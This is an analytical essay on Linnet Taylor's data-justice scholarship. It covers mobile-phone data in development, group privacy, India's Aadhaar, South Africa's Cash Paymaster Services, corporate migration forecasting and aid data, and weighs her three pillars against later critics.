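# Linnet Taylor on data justice and global power in AI governance

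## How did research on poorer countries lead Linnet Taylor to study the power of data?

Linnet Taylor studies data governance, meaning the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, use and benefit from data. Her central claim is that powerful firms and states build and run most data and AI systems, while the people most exposed to those systems have little say in them. She came to this work from development studies, which examines poverty and economic change in the global South (the lower- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America).

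Taylor took her doctorate at the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton and did fieldwork in Ghana on the spread of digital technology and on people's travel and networks abroad. She then spent two years at the Oxford Internet Institute, followed by a fellowship in Amsterdam on the ethics of using big data in development policy. In 2016 she joined Tilburg University, where she led the Global Data Justice project and became professor of international data governance in 2021. The International Institute of Social Studies announced in *Appointment of Professor Linnet Taylor as Chair in Global Digital Politics* her move to The Hague from September 2026, to work on PublicLab, a project on the governance of digital experiments.

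Mobile phones spread across Africa while Taylor was doing her doctorate. In 2005, 12.4 per cent of Africans had a mobile subscription; by 2012, 63.5 per cent did, according to statistics Taylor cites in *No place to hide?* (2016). Each phone left records with the company that connected it. This is an example of datafication, which means turning people's lives and behaviour into digital data that others can analyse and act on. In *Global Data Justice* (2019), an interview with Annika Richterich and Pablo Abend, Taylor describes how datafication changed her own field. Outsiders could now study people's movements, spending and politics in a country without going there. Mobile operators and technology companies came into development work with assumptions about poverty and migration that were quite different from those of existing researchers.

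A later article, *Datafication, Power and Control in Development* (2022), disputes that any of this is new, since governments and companies have kept paper records on people since the early modern period. That seems right, but Taylor's worry still applies. The article's historical cases show that pooled records can outlast their original purpose and be used for worse ones, and a phone company can pool records far faster than a clerk could.

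### Being counted and being watched

Taylor starts from the idea that one person can have conflicting interests. Someone without a birth certificate, a registered plot of land or a bank account has much to gain from being counted. Taylor and Schroeder (2014), in *Is bigger better?*, draw here on Morten Jerven's book on African development statistics, which found that reliable figures are often missing and that governments lack the means to collect them. They also point to Kibera, Nairobi's largest slum, where residents mapped their own neighbourhoods and used the maps to claim public services.

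But counting people through their phones also puts them under surveillance, and Taylor insists on that word. In the 2019 interview, she grants that surveillance can serve care but says it usually turns into control. She warns that people who dislike what the US National Security Agency does with their own data should not assume that similar methods are harmless when used on the poor. Development scholars, who knew about the benefits, were hardly talking to surveillance scholars, who knew about the dangers but worked mostly on rich countries.

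Her first publications on the subject are fairly hopeful. In *Big data and positive change in the developing world*, Taylor, Cowls and colleagues (2014) reported on a workshop of practitioners, researchers and data specialists. They saw promise in four uses of big data: advocacy, analysis and prediction, exchanging information, and holding authorities to account. They also warned that companies, governments and organisations from the global North dominated the debate on privacy, and urged civil society groups to join it.

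The workshop's white paper, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Big data and positive social change in the developing world* (2014), has a good but small example of a benefit. The Grameen Foundation, a microfinance charity, ran a phone service in Uganda that let farmers look up information on crops, livestock and weather. Staff noticed an unusual number of searches from one region and sent an agricultural officer to investigate. The cause was a new crop pest, and they contained it before it spread. It helped that the farmers had chosen to use the service and that the staff followed up the searches with a visit.

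### From a trace of calls to an estimate

Research on phone records usually has neither advantage. Taylor looked most closely at the Data for Development challenge of 2012–13, in which the mobile operator Orange released 2.5 billion records of calls and text messages from about five million customers in Côte d'Ivoire. The United Nations and the World Economic Forum endorsed the project, and research teams around the world applied for the data. *Is bigger better?* reports that 250 teams received them, while *No place to hide?* reports 150.

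Each such record contains a code in place of the customer's name, a time, and the antenna that handled the call. If the same code appears at an antenna in Abidjan on Monday and at one in a northern town on Thursday, the analyst infers that somebody travelled. To estimate how many people travelled, the analyst must then scale up from Orange's customers to the whole population. Orange had five million customers in a population of 22 million, so in the simplest calculation each customer stands for 4.4 inhabitants, and a thousand codes moving north count as 4,400 travellers. This estimate holds only if everyone else moves about as Orange's customers do. Taylor and Schroeder point out that the size of the bias from this assumption was unknown.

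Estimating poverty and gender takes more guesswork because the records don't contain them, so analysts have to use other information in the records as a proxy. Researchers have estimated income from the way people buy airtime, and the GSMA, the operators' trade association, has published a toolkit that uses machine learning to estimate a subscriber's gender. In the 2019 interview, Taylor questions whether anybody checked these guesses against people whose income or gender they already knew. If not, the method is experimental, which limits what a government or aid agency should do based on the results.

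The people missing from these estimates are often the ones an aid agency most wants to find. Children, the elderly, women and the poorest are less likely to use a phone. A family that shares one looks like a single traveller, while a person with SIM cards from rival networks may look like several. Poor users call less, so their last known location becomes outdated, and a refugee whose battery dies still appears to be near the last antenna the phone reached. People fleeing violence may head for forests or borders with few antennas, so, as Taylor observes, the least safe can be the least visible. *Challenges and Potential Opportunities of Mobile Phone Call Detail Records* (2018), a review of health research, reports the same problems with uneven ownership and shared phones.

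Older handsets worsen the problem because they produce less data. In *Towards a contextual and inclusive data studies*, Taylor warns researchers not to mistake globally available data for globally representative data. The handset gap has since narrowed. Smartphones made up 49 per cent of connections in sub-Saharan Africa in 2022, according to industry figures in *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa*.

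Despite these problems, the method worked well in Haiti. After the 2010 earthquake, a research group called Flowminder, led by Linus Bengtsson of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, obtained the positions of 1.9 million SIM cards from the country's largest operator, covering 42 days before the disaster and 158 days after. The group estimated how many people had left Port-au-Prince and where they had gone, sent reports to relief agencies, and identified areas at risk when cholera broke out. Its figures disagreed with those responders were using at the time, but a later household survey by the United Nations Population Fund produced figures close to Flowminder's. Flowminder's estimates also compared well with those of the national civil protection agency, whose staff had counted buses and ships.

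Haiti was a favourable case. The operator covered 90 per cent of the population, according to Taylor and Schroeder, and the researchers adjusted for shared phones. They could also test whether people without phones had moved in similar ways, but only because somebody had carried out an ordinary survey. The survey also confirmed the estimates of movement, but this does not show that more aid reached the displaced.

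In Côte d'Ivoire, by contrast, the challenge produced 74 papers, but national authorities had no part in setting its aims and only one team visited the country. The winning entry in the development category proposed improvements to public transport in Abidjan using data on the formal network, which accounts for only 10 to 30 per cent of the city's transport. Small informal operators provide the rest. Peter van der Mede, who led one of the teams, told Taylor it felt strange to present a transport model at a conference with nobody from Côte d'Ivoire in the room. Taylor and Schroeder concluded that the project may have done more for data science than for development.

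### Companies as development actors

Orange was nervous about one result, a team's estimates of economic output around each of the country's 1,300 antennas. Nicolas de Cordes, an Orange vice-president who helped direct the project, told the researchers that such detailed figures could change how the World Bank and the United Nations distribute money, and that they might not match official statistics, which were sometimes several years out of date.

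Taylor and Dennis Broeders (2015) base an argument about power on cases like this in *In the name of Development*. First, they argue, companies that partner with public bodies are becoming development actors in their own right because they hold the data. Second, commercial data are increasingly used to create what Taylor and Broeders call data doubles, which are digital representations of a country, or of something happening in it, that exist alongside the national statistics and sometimes replace them. One example is a map of economic output by antenna. *Mariana Mazzucato's proposals for data governance are concerning*, a blog post that draws on their article and its 60 interviews, describes how, in practice, telecoms companies bypass the national statistics office by giving data to international organisations and consultancies.

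That was arguably a gain in Argentina, where the government interfered with the official price index from 2007 and dismissed the staff responsible for it. Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that collected prices from supermarket websites and used them to compile an index. His index, the double in this case, matched the prices shoppers saw better than the official one did. Argentines could check it against their own grocery bills, as Taylor and Schroeder note, but an Ivorian villager has no comparable way to test an estimate of output around the nearest antenna.

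Taylor and Broeders see a shift from legibility to visibility behind both trends. Legibility is James Scott's term for what states achieve when they simplify a population in order to govern it, through censuses, maps and tax rolls. Visibility means being seen, counted or tracked through data, possibly now by a company abroad. Boluwatife Ajibola, reviewing the article for a London School of Economics blog, links the older kind of data to accountability as well as control. That link has some merit, since Kenyans have repeatedly rejected censuses in which they felt underrepresented, and it is hard to reject a count that a foreign firm made without telling anyone. But Taylor does not keep the two terms entirely separate. A year later she wrote that phone records make people legible without making anyone accountable to them, and she seems to care about accountability whichever term she uses.

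### Why removing names does not remove the risk

Orange took privacy seriously, although Côte d'Ivoire had not signed the regional privacy rules that its neighbours followed and the company's local staff said the regulator imposed barely any constraints. De Cordes's team removed the names, applied the strictest standards it knew of, made researchers sign an agreement not to pass the data on, and invited outsiders to try to break the anonymity.

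Sharad and Danezis showed how somebody might identify the people behind the codes in the dataset. The attack needs no clever computing. If one person in a small village uses the phone far more than anyone else, the neighbours know who it is. An attacker could buy that person's call history from them and look in the dataset for the code with the same pattern of calls. The history also lists whom the person called and when, so the attacker could put names to those codes too and work outwards through the network, exposing many people without their consent.

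The most original point in *No place to hide?* is that even perfect anonymity would not protect groups. The usual techniques obscure individuals but keep the group visible, because researchers want to study the group. In a conflict, an attacker may be looking for the group too. The Orange data came from a period of civil war and showed the ethnic and geographic shape of people's networks. A militia could target a community by learning where it was moving, without knowing anyone's name. Taylor later developed this idea as group privacy.

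Taylor expected harm to come through function creep, the gradual reuse of data for purposes increasingly far from the original one. American emergency services gained access to phone locations to save people in danger, and the police later obtained it too. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that many governments were using mobile data for mass surveillance. These precedents are sound, but neither involves a development dataset being used against the people in it. Her closest example concerns potential rather than actual misuse. Orange added an ethical review to its second challenge, which used data from Senegal, and the reviewers found significant potential for misuse in proposals to model quarantine policy during the Ebola epidemic. The 2016 paper therefore shows that the danger was real and the safeguards were improvised, but not how often such data cause harm.

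The people she had interviewed did not dismiss the problem. Bengtsson, de Cordes and Vincent Blondel, the mathematician who organised the Orange challenge, co-wrote *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (2018) with de Montjoye, Gambs and others. But *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* (2024), a review of 118 papers and 149 datasets on individual mobility, found that researchers had not consistently followed a set of guidelines on acceptable data governance.

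### Which public, and whose good?

By the middle of the decade, many aid organisations wanted to treat phone data as a public good, too useful for companies to keep to themselves. The Benton Institute's *Enabling Humanitarian Use of Mobile Phone Data* summarises an argument, made during the Ebola epidemic, that privacy concerns and regulation were making it much harder than it should have been for operators to share data. One of Taylor's interviewees, who worked on humanitarian data sharing, argued that failing to analyse people's data could itself violate their rights if the analysis would bring them emergency relief.

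In *The ethics of big data as a public good*, Taylor (2016) responds with the two questions in her subtitle, "which public" and "whose good". The value of data in an emergency does not settle who is obliged to share them with whom. She describes corporate data as an ecosystem of rights, duties and claims that often conflict, and observes that the "responsible data" movement was making little progress with the mobile operators, who held the most valuable records. Privacy was only one reason for their reluctance. De Cordes had also worried that the Ivorian release would show competitors Orange's market share at each antenna.

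That reluctance weakened four years later. Buckee, Balsari and Schroeder recount in *Making data for good better* (2022) that technology companies made aggregated data on people's movements widely available during the COVID-19 pandemic. The companies still set the terms. In *Data sharing and collaborations with Telco data during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Vodafone says that sharing should be lawful, ethical and socially acceptable, but also voluntary, market-driven and fairly paid. Under that arrangement the operator, not its subscribers or their government, decides whether a need is serious enough to justify sharing data.

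## What does Taylor mean by data justice?

In 2017, there was no agreed standard for judging an operator's own decisions about when to share phone records. Taylor proposed one that year in her article *What Is Data Justice?* She defines data justice as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented and treated" through the digital data they produce. She argues that just as a society needs an idea of justice before it can establish the rule of law, it needs an idea of data justice before it can tell which uses of data are ethical.

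Others connected data with justice before Taylor did. In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a review by the Alan Turing Institute in London, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to Jeffrey Johnson's work on power imbalances in open government data, Lina Dencik and colleagues' work on activists who resist surveillance, and Richard Heeks and Jaco Renken's work on international development. All of these researchers found debates about privacy, security and individual rights too narrow, and Taylor combined their ideas in one framework.

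Taylor's main idea is to treat negative and positive freedoms together. Privacy is usually considered a negative freedom, or freedom from interference. A positive freedom is the ability to do or obtain something, such as a pension that the state pays because it knows you exist. In a paper on the project that Taylor later led, de Souza and Martin (2021) argue that privacy, non-discrimination and the choice not to use a technology belong in the same framework as representation and access to data.

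### Three pillars

(In)visibility, one of what Taylor calls the pillars of her framework, combines access to representation through data with informational privacy. In the 2019 interview, she says that people should be visible when this is reasonable under the social contract and benefits them, but not just because a company can extract value from their everyday lives. In *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all*, a study for the European Parliament that Taylor co-wrote, Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues (2022) say that people should, for example, appear in data when they register to vote, claim benefits or face a threat to public health, but should be able to withdraw from commercial profiling, unwarranted surveillance and identity systems that turn public goods into private wealth. Cases in between are harder, such as when someone with an infectious disease wants to be invisible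 but public health calls for visibility. Taylor's wording leaves open whose judgement prevails.

The (dis)engagement pillar combines sharing in the benefits of data with autonomy over which technologies to use. It would require more equal access to technology and forbid public authorities from forcing people onto commercial platforms. Taylor's example is a school or police force that insists on communicating through WhatsApp or Facebook. She concludes that if people cannot choose whether to deal with an institution, those dealings should not involve the commercial sale of their data. This rule may be the most usable part of the framework, because people can apply it without first agreeing on what privacy is.

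Under the antidiscrimination pillar, people need "to be protected from and to challenge data-driven discrimination", in the 2017 wording quoted by Data Smart Schools' *What is 'data justice'?* (2019). Suppose a lender scores applicants by how they buy airtime and rejects most of those who top up in small amounts. Rejected applicants learn only that they were rejected. They have no basis for a challenge because they don't know the rule or how other applicants fared.

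In the 2022 version of the pillar, Lopez Solano and colleagues address this problem directly, stating that people should not be made responsible for protecting themselves from systems they generally cannot see. They assign that duty to government, which must protect the public both individually and collectively. Government can do this by regulating companies, but not by letting them write and enforce their own codes. The 2022 version also refers to harm and exploitation in general, whereas the 2017 article named discrimination. The broader wording covers more cases but is harder to apply, since people disagree about what counts as exploitation.

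Taylor had already given her reasons in the 2019 interview, when asked how much data literacy her framework requires. She values education and cites the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire on its power to help people articulate their own choices. But she says that because data markets are opaque by design, telling people to be responsible for their data mostly diverts attention from weak regulation.

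### Capabilities and moments of truth

Taylor's framework builds on the work of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Sen judges a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, such as being healthy, educated or politically recognised. Because people start from different circumstances, they may need different things to reach the same capability. Being listed in a government database, for example, may get one child into school but expose another child's family to deportation, so giving both families the same data rights would not make them equally free.

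Sen thought a theory of justice should do more than describe a perfectly just society, and that people should work out through public reasoning which freedoms matter and how to reduce injustice. That left Taylor with the empirical question of how people in different parts of the world reason about data. Her Global Data Justice project ran from 2018 to 2023 with funding from the European Research Council. *Global data justice in the era of big data*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, gives the project's aim as understanding different perspectives worldwide on the just governance of data technologies.

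The plan was for researchers to first use ethnography and case studies to learn how people experience datafication, and then bring those people into debate with policymakers and technology developers. In the first stage they looked for "moments of truth", a term Taylor borrowed from Esther Görnemann, a researcher in Vienna, for occasions when people notice bad data governance. Examples include Snowden's revelations and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused people's data in election campaigns. People in two countries may talk about privacy in very different terms, but researchers can compare what each group was trying to protect when it complained. Recurring concerns could then guide global data governance.

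A weakness of the method is that moments of truth are easier to find where the press and the courts are fairly free, because a scandal needs someone to expose it and somewhere to complain. Taylor observed in 2019 that China's social credit system seemed to worry people in the West much more than people in China. She took this as a sign of what Westerners fear about combined public and private monitoring, which is plausible. But the difference is much weaker evidence of what Chinese citizens think, since they may have good reasons not to say.

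The project's findings for the European Parliament concern institutions more than public opinion. Lopez Solano and colleagues found four main ways of understanding data: as a tradeable asset, a commons, a strategic national asset and a component of people's identities. More than one of these often applies to the same data. Many countries have copied the EU's division between personal and non-personal data, largely because they need the EU to recognise their laws as adequate. The team also found that popular remedies work only when tied to a clear public goal. In some regions, for example, large technology companies had used the idea of data trusts, in which an independent body looks after people's data, to gain control over the data's public value.

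One of the study's examples does fit the idea of a moment of truth. In 2021 WhatsApp announced a change to its policy on sharing data with Facebook. Europeans could opt out because of EU data protection law, but Indians could not. Many Indian users moved to rival services such as Signal, and the Indian government objected, using the European arrangement as its benchmark. Indians and Europeans evidently shared a concern in this case. But comparing laws and institutions cannot settle the larger question of whether all the regions Taylor cares about share such concerns.

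### The pillars applied to Aadhaar

Taylor's best example of applying her framework is Aadhaar, India's national identity database, which links a number to each person's fingerprints and iris scans. Nandan Nilekani, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, led its creation. Taylor says it was meant partly to deliver welfare more efficiently and partly to give business a new way to drive social and political change. Civil society organisations complained that companies could use the database to demand access to the same records through which people received welfare and other basic rights.

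On 26 September 2018, India's Supreme Court allowed the government to keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare benefits but stopped private companies from demanding it. Taylor quotes a passage from the judgment that describes linking biometric information to SIM cards as a grave threat to privacy, liberty and autonomy.

The (in)visibility pillar leads to much the same result. A villager without a birth certificate gains from being on the register. The state has a good reason to know who is claiming subsidised rice, but a phone company has no comparable reason to see the villager's records.

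The (dis)engagement pillar is stricter. Poor families cannot choose to do without rations, so under it no company should profit from the data they hand over to get them. Taylor also says that people should not have to use digital channels for functions of citizenship. Taken literally, this would require the government to offer a paper alternative to anyone who wanted one, which the court did not do.

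The antidiscrimination pillar would matter at the ration shop if the scanners failed more often on the worn fingerprints of manual labourers than on those of office workers. To each labourer, the problem would look like a faulty machine, and only someone with records from many shops could see the pattern. The 2022 version of the pillar would require the government to look for it.

Taylor concludes that the Aadhaar dispute was less about data protection than about legitimacy, the accepted right to exercise power over the public. Previously, people knowingly gave information to the state and could expect something in return. Once companies become involved, people no longer see what they are providing or know how others will use it. Taylor credits the Indian court with starting to set limits on what companies may do in areas that used to belong to the state.

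### Harm to groups that nobody names

Aadhaar identifies individuals, but Taylor had already argued that the Ivorian phone records could endanger a community without naming anyone. She returned to this problem in *Group Privacy* (2017), which she edited with the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot. Group privacy is a group's interest in not being identified, sorted or targeted as a group.

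The 2019 interview mentions research on mobile phone data in Turkey that tried to detect undocumented workers from their movements. If such an analysis showed many refugees' phones travelling to the same industrial district every morning, the police could raid the workshops there. The workers would be harmed as a group, but none of them could point to a misused personal record. Taylor notes that most of what happens to undocumented people after they are identified does not benefit them.

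The usual objection is that a group of this kind cannot hold rights. A trade union's members know they belong to it, and its officers can speak for it. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) observe in *Data justice* that Indigenous peoples have formed a movement to decide for themselves how others collect and use data about them. But "phones that reach this district before seven" is a category in an analyst's program. Its members do not know it exists, and it changes if the analyst moves the cut-off to half past seven, so it is hard to see who could bring a claim on its behalf.

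This is a good argument against giving rights to such groups, but the interest Taylor wants to protect remains. A legislature could ban the use of phone records to plan immigration raids without deciding whether the workers form a group with rights. The later version of the antidiscrimination pillar works in roughly this way, since a government can have a duty to protect people collectively even when they cannot organise a complaint.

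Government researchers routinely sort people into groups of this kind. Taylor discusses their work in a chapter titled *Data Justice, Computational Social Science and Policy*. Computational social science uses large datasets and computing power to study society, and fairness matters more once officials act on the results. A poor estimate of where poverty is concentrated may do little harm in a journal, but a ministry can use it to decide which districts receive money. Applying the three pillars to that ministry would mean asking who is missing from the data, whether people could have stayed out of it, and who is responsible for finding the mistakes.

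### Influence and criticism

Taylor's definition has become a standard reference. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero write that some of her pillars have moved into debates on data governance, citing proposals for data trusts and for commons in which people share data for social benefit. These proposals do resemble Taylor's pillars, but that does not show that their proponents got the idea from her.

Leslie and colleagues tested the definition in an online survey. Of 28 respondents in 13 countries, 16 agreed that it captured their idea of data justice, ten strongly agreed and two were undecided. This is weak evidence of wide support, because 21 of the 28 had advanced degrees and the organisers recruited partly through their own networks. The comments are more useful. Some respondents found the definition too broad, or complained that it did not explain "fairness". Others said it treats people as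 passive objects of data collection and leaves out colonial history.

The review agrees with much of this, but it is also the most detailed criticism to address Taylor by name. It argues that a focus on visibility captures only some of the ways power works. It finds the choice to adopt or refuse a technology too passive, because people could also help design it or decide whether anyone should build it. It also warns that "Taylor's three pillars", like similar frameworks, risk starting from technology and its economics instead of older injustices such as racism and colonial rule. It proposes six pillars of its own: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge.

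The six pillars are broader than Taylor's three but less useful for deciding specific cases. Leslie and colleagues present them as aids to reflection, not as a definition, whereas a court can at least use Taylor's pillars to conclude that a phone company should not demand someone's welfare records. The criticism about power is harder to answer, because Taylor's pillars describe how others should treat people but not how people without power could obtain that treatment.

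The review also remarks that the first wave of data justice research drew its ideas about both problems and possible remedies mainly from Anglo-European academia. This remark is about the field as a whole, and the review cites Taylor's later work among the calls for a more global approach. Her project attempted such an approach, although its starting hypotheses came from a European university.

Taylor has not answered the review point by point, but some of her work is relevant to it. In 2019 she had already said that data governance must be built from the bottom up as well as from the top down. The European Parliament study, which appeared three months after the review, gives civil society a central role. It also traces the use of fingerprinting from colonial India to South Africa, where British administrators used it to control workers and enforce racial divisions. Her analysis therefore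 includes history, although none of the pillars is named after it.

Data Smart Schools draw more confrontational conclusions from the concept than Taylor does. They present data justice as a matter for protest, disobedience and disruption, and doubt that better regulation will solve the problem. Taylor says she aims to start a dialogue that includes the people affected, not to name and shame companies.

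Dencik (2025), in *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, argues that European policymakers, companies and campaigners have adopted the language of justice but mostly turned it into individual rights, technical fixes and market solutions. Drawing on Marxist and feminist thought, she calls for collective responses instead. For example, workplaces with works councils, as in Germany, are better equipped to deal with intrusive data systems than those where each employee has only a personal right to see the data. Individual rights can still achieve something, as in a Dutch case Dencik mentions, where campaigners used human rights law to defeat SyRI, a data-driven system used in welfare.

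Dencik does not discuss the 2017 article, and she cites Taylor only as her co-author on a paper about corporate data ethics. Taylor and Dencik hold similar views on this question. Taylor's team had told the European Parliament in 2022 that data governance should centre on collective decision-making. But Taylor's first two pillars are still about a person controlling their visibility and choosing their technology, which makes them easy to reduce to a privacy setting and an opt-out button.

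In *The politics of data justice*, Akbari (2024) argues that many participatory approaches offer people only exit or voice, the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organisation and complaining to it. She says these approaches assume that individuals are free to decide, overlook how datafication dehumanises people, and barely address authoritarian states. Akbari is criticising the field in general, but her argument fits Taylor's framework fairly well, since disengagement is a form of exit and public dialogue is a form of voice.

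Taylor has a partial answer. Lopez Solano and colleagues hold that consent is invalid unless people have the legal and institutional power to refuse, so an opt-out alone would not satisfy them. But their solution depends on a government willing to protect its people. The same study mentions China's use of biometric identification to track and control Uighurs, a case in which the state is causing the harm it should prevent. Taylor looks to civil society, lawyers, activists and academics to pressure governments, but in such a state they may be in danger themselves.

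## What happens when technology companies take over public tasks such as migration control, aid and health?

In *Public Actors Without Public Values*, Taylor (2021) warns that companies increasingly do the work of government, even in democracies, but the rules that restrain governments mostly don't apply to them. She concedes that her approach has little to offer people in genuinely authoritarian states, who must first resist authoritarianism itself.

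Taylor describes three ways technology companies gain this power. The first is through a government contract, for example to pay out welfare. The second is by having so many users that a company can influence a whole population without any agreement with the state. When Facebook proposed its own currency, Libra, in 2019, France's finance minister objected that a company with more than two billion users was threatening countries' monetary sovereignty. The third is a hybrid, in which a government invites a company into a public service but refuses to regulate what it does there.

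One of her hybrids is a 2019 agreement that let Amazon use content, data and materials from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) so that its Alexa voice assistant could answer health questions. Amazon could build products from the material and pass it to other companies, while the NHS received no payment and had no control over how the material was used. The Department of Health withheld parts of the contract because publication might "prejudice the commercial interests of Amazon". It also said that the public's interest lay mainly in personal data, which the withheld clauses did not cover. Taylor replies that taxpayers fund the NHS and can reasonably ask who profits from it. This is a good argument for publishing the contract, but Amazon gained little power over patients because they could still ask a doctor.

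### Cash Paymaster Services and domination

Taylor is most concerned about domination, which she identifies by three conditions taken from the political theorist Frank Lovett: one party has more power than another, the weaker party depends on the stronger, and the stronger can use its power arbitrarily. She applies the idea to companies, whereas philosophers had mostly applied it to states. Her clearest case is Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), which the South African government hired to pay welfare grants electronically.

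The imbalance came from the company's technology and data. CPS was the only provider because it could transfer money electronically and verify recipients' identities biometrically. The recipients were poor, and many were not used to digital systems or to English, which CPS used with them.

Recipients also depended on CPS because they could not collect their grants elsewhere. They had to consent to the company's use of their data, as if signing up for an app. Taylor calls this consent hollow because recipients were claiming what the state already owed them as citizens. The state came to depend on CPS too. Even after a legal challenge established that CPS had engaged in corrupt practices, the company kept its contract because ending it would have interrupted the payments.

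CPS could use its position arbitrarily. It used the data from grant payments to create a private marketplace, where other subsidiaries of its parent company, Net1, sold products and services and took the price directly from recipients' welfare accounts. Neither the recipients nor the court could simply replace CPS.

CPS fits the three marks better than most of Taylor's examples. Social media companies also have great power over what people see, but someone who dislikes the news Facebook shows them can read a newspaper instead.

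Taylor concludes from cases like this that companies that people cannot refuse may have to meet public-sector standards. What she calls a thin view of legitimacy requires a company only to obey the law and keep to its own mission. She wants a thicker version, which requires a company that acts on the public to justify its power to the public. She borrows the philosopher Jean Hampton's distinction between "convention consent", which people give when they cooperate because they see no reasonable alternative, and "endorsement consent", which they give when they think the authority is morally justified. CPS could claim only convention consent from most of its recipients.

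To make the standard more practical, Taylor adapts five questions that the British politician Tony Benn used to ask powerful people. She would ask how a company's technology affects people at scale, whether a stated purpose limits what it does, whether it is accountable for its effects, whether the public can see and challenge its contracts, and whether its involvement will end. South Africans challenged CPS in court, so the contract passed part of the fourth test, but it failed Benn's original version of the fifth, "how can we get rid of you?"

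### Would ordinary law be enough?

The CPS case could also be seen as an ordinary failure of contracting. A better contract would have banned marketing to recipients and required CPS to help a successor take over. Competition law could have stopped Net1 from using one monopoly to sell other products, and data protection law could have stopped it from reusing the payment data. These measures would probably have prevented much of the harm. Taylor calls data protection and competition law the main practical tools for limiting a company like Facebook.

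Taylor replies that competition, contracts and data protection law each leave gaps. Competition protects customers who can switch, but a company may act on people who never chose to be its customers. A contract binds only a company that has signed one. Data protection law relies on individuals understanding what happens to their data, but much of the data that affects them consists of inferences they never see. Taylor also notes that the EU's data protection regulation requires public authorities, but not companies, to find a basis in law for using data. A company can therefore start to shape public health without any law giving it that role.

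Shaw, Sethi and Cassel (2020) are more hopeful. Their paper, *Social license for the use of big data in the COVID-19 era*, sets out principles of data law and governance that could help big data projects earn a "social license", or public approval. Taylor doubts that approval proves much when people don't know how a company makes its money. She cites research by Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who found that Americans often felt any response to corporate power was meaningless. People who feel this way may keep using a service without approving of it.

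Taylor shows that existing law has gaps, but not that lawmakers need a theory of legitimacy to fill them. Many of her remedies are themselves legal and institutional, such as more open contracts, public watchdogs and parliamentary committees. Her approach does differ from data protection law, which mainly regulates how companies handle data, because she wants the state to answer first for its decision to involve a company.

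### A market in migration statistics

Migration shows what can happen when nobody asks that first question. *A Crisis of Opportunity* (Taylor and Meissner, 2020) draws on about 200 formal and informal interviews from 2012 to 2019 to study how companies began producing migration statistics for European governments.

The EU's 2011 migration policy called for a "risk-based approach" to its borders and greater use of modern technology. In 2015, over 1.2 million people applied for asylum in the EU for the first time, and policymakers wanted to know who would come next. In 2017 the European Commission and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN body, called for "big data for migration", which meant using sources such as phone records, satellite images and social media posts to track and forecast movement. At one workshop, a policymaker said that data with a large margin of error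 would still be better than none, so companies could offer products that did not yet work well.

To forecast migration, a company first has to decide who counts as a migrant in its data. It might count anyone who tweets about a particular place, or anyone who travels in a group between two places. Government statisticians have to explain their definitions, but a company can choose whichever one best matches its buyers' worries. European buyers worried about irregular arrivals, so companies sold them forecasts of risk to the destination country rather than to the travellers. These forecasts made migration look like something to control, which created demand for more forecasts.

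Suppose a woman in Aleppo posts that her cousin has reached Munich. A program that counts mentions of German cities may treat her post as a sign that she intends to leave. She will never learn of this inference, so she cannot correct it.

In 2015 a senior Microsoft executive told a meeting on humanitarian data that the company was proposing a service for European police and governments that would analyse social media posts by Syrians waiting at the Hungarian border. "A refugee camp is essentially something you can treat as a prison," the executive said, explaining that the aim was to track people after they left and prevent them from "offending again", although living in a refugee camp is not an offence. This was a sales proposal and does not show that any police force bought the service.

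Taylor and Meissner studied a pilot by the Dutch statistics office and CGI, a data consultancy. Using data from Syria in 2015, the team tested whether Arabic tweets that seemed to express an intention to migrate correlated with movements of people visible from satellites. The team had one Arabic speaker, who recruited others through his own contacts, but no Syrians and no translator for Syria's other languages. The statistics office's project manager concluded that social media contained too little relevant information to be a reliable source on refugee flows.

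The IOM, the European Asylum Support Office and Frontex, the EU's border agency, nevertheless took an interest in the work. CGI was eager to continue, but the statistics office stopped because it had found no client or other funding. The pilot therefore supports only part of Taylor and Meissner's argument. The company had reason to promote a method its public partner considered unreliable, but interest from border agencies did not bring the statisticians a paying client.

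Outsiders can learn little about what the agencies bought. Taylor recounts that in 2019 Frontex received a freedom-of-information request for its documents on the Big Data for Migration projects. Frontex identified 28 documents and refused to release 27, saying that disclosure would harm companies' commercial interests and that it saw no overriding public interest. A company may have good reason to keep its prices or software secret, but without the documents, outsiders can't check how the companies defined a migrant or how often their forecasts were wrong.

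Supporters of these statistics have a reasonable case. Conventional figures on global migration are limited, and forecasts based on them are poor. The legal scholar Ana Beduschi has argued that big data could help well-meaning states and humanitarian organisations identify migrants' needs and protect them from danger. The IOM and the consultancy McKinsey have described benefits for both migrants and governments. The Haitian phone data had already shown that similar methods could help relief agencies find displaced people.

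Taylor and Meissner answer that such arguments leave out who is paying. A forecast that 5,000 people will reach a border town next week could help the town prepare beds or help the police turn people back. The agencies that created this market were mostly interested in control. That is a strong argument against letting border agencies commission the forecasts, but not against forecasting itself. Taylor and Meissner also think the new data could be combined with existing research to understand why people move and what they need.

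### Aid and the right to complain

People who depend on aid are in an even weaker position than most migrants in these forecasts, because they may have to hand over data to get food. The UN's World Food Programme made an agreement with Palantir, a US data analytics company that had worked on predictive policing. Taylor describes the company's new role as planning aid logistics for 92 million people. Better planning could get food to more of them, but her main concern is what a person could do if the software caused harm.

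Taylor gives the example of a Syrian refugee in Lebanon, who would first have to find out what Palantir was doing with the data and then make a claim against either a company in the United States or a UN body with legal immunity. The claim would have to go through Lebanon, whose data protection law was meant more to promote commerce than to protect people. Taylor connects this problem with what the philosopher Nancy Fraser calls abnormal justice, in which people disagree about what justice concerns, who is owed it and how it should be decided.

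As with Aadhaar, people who decline to register may get no help. Technology companies have also used refugees to test new forms of identification, including blockchain records and "self-sovereign" identity, in which people hold their own digital credentials. Taylor warns that this gives companies a new market and a way to demonstrate products they can then sell elsewhere. CPS showed that digital systems can also exclude people who are entitled to help but struggle to use the technology.

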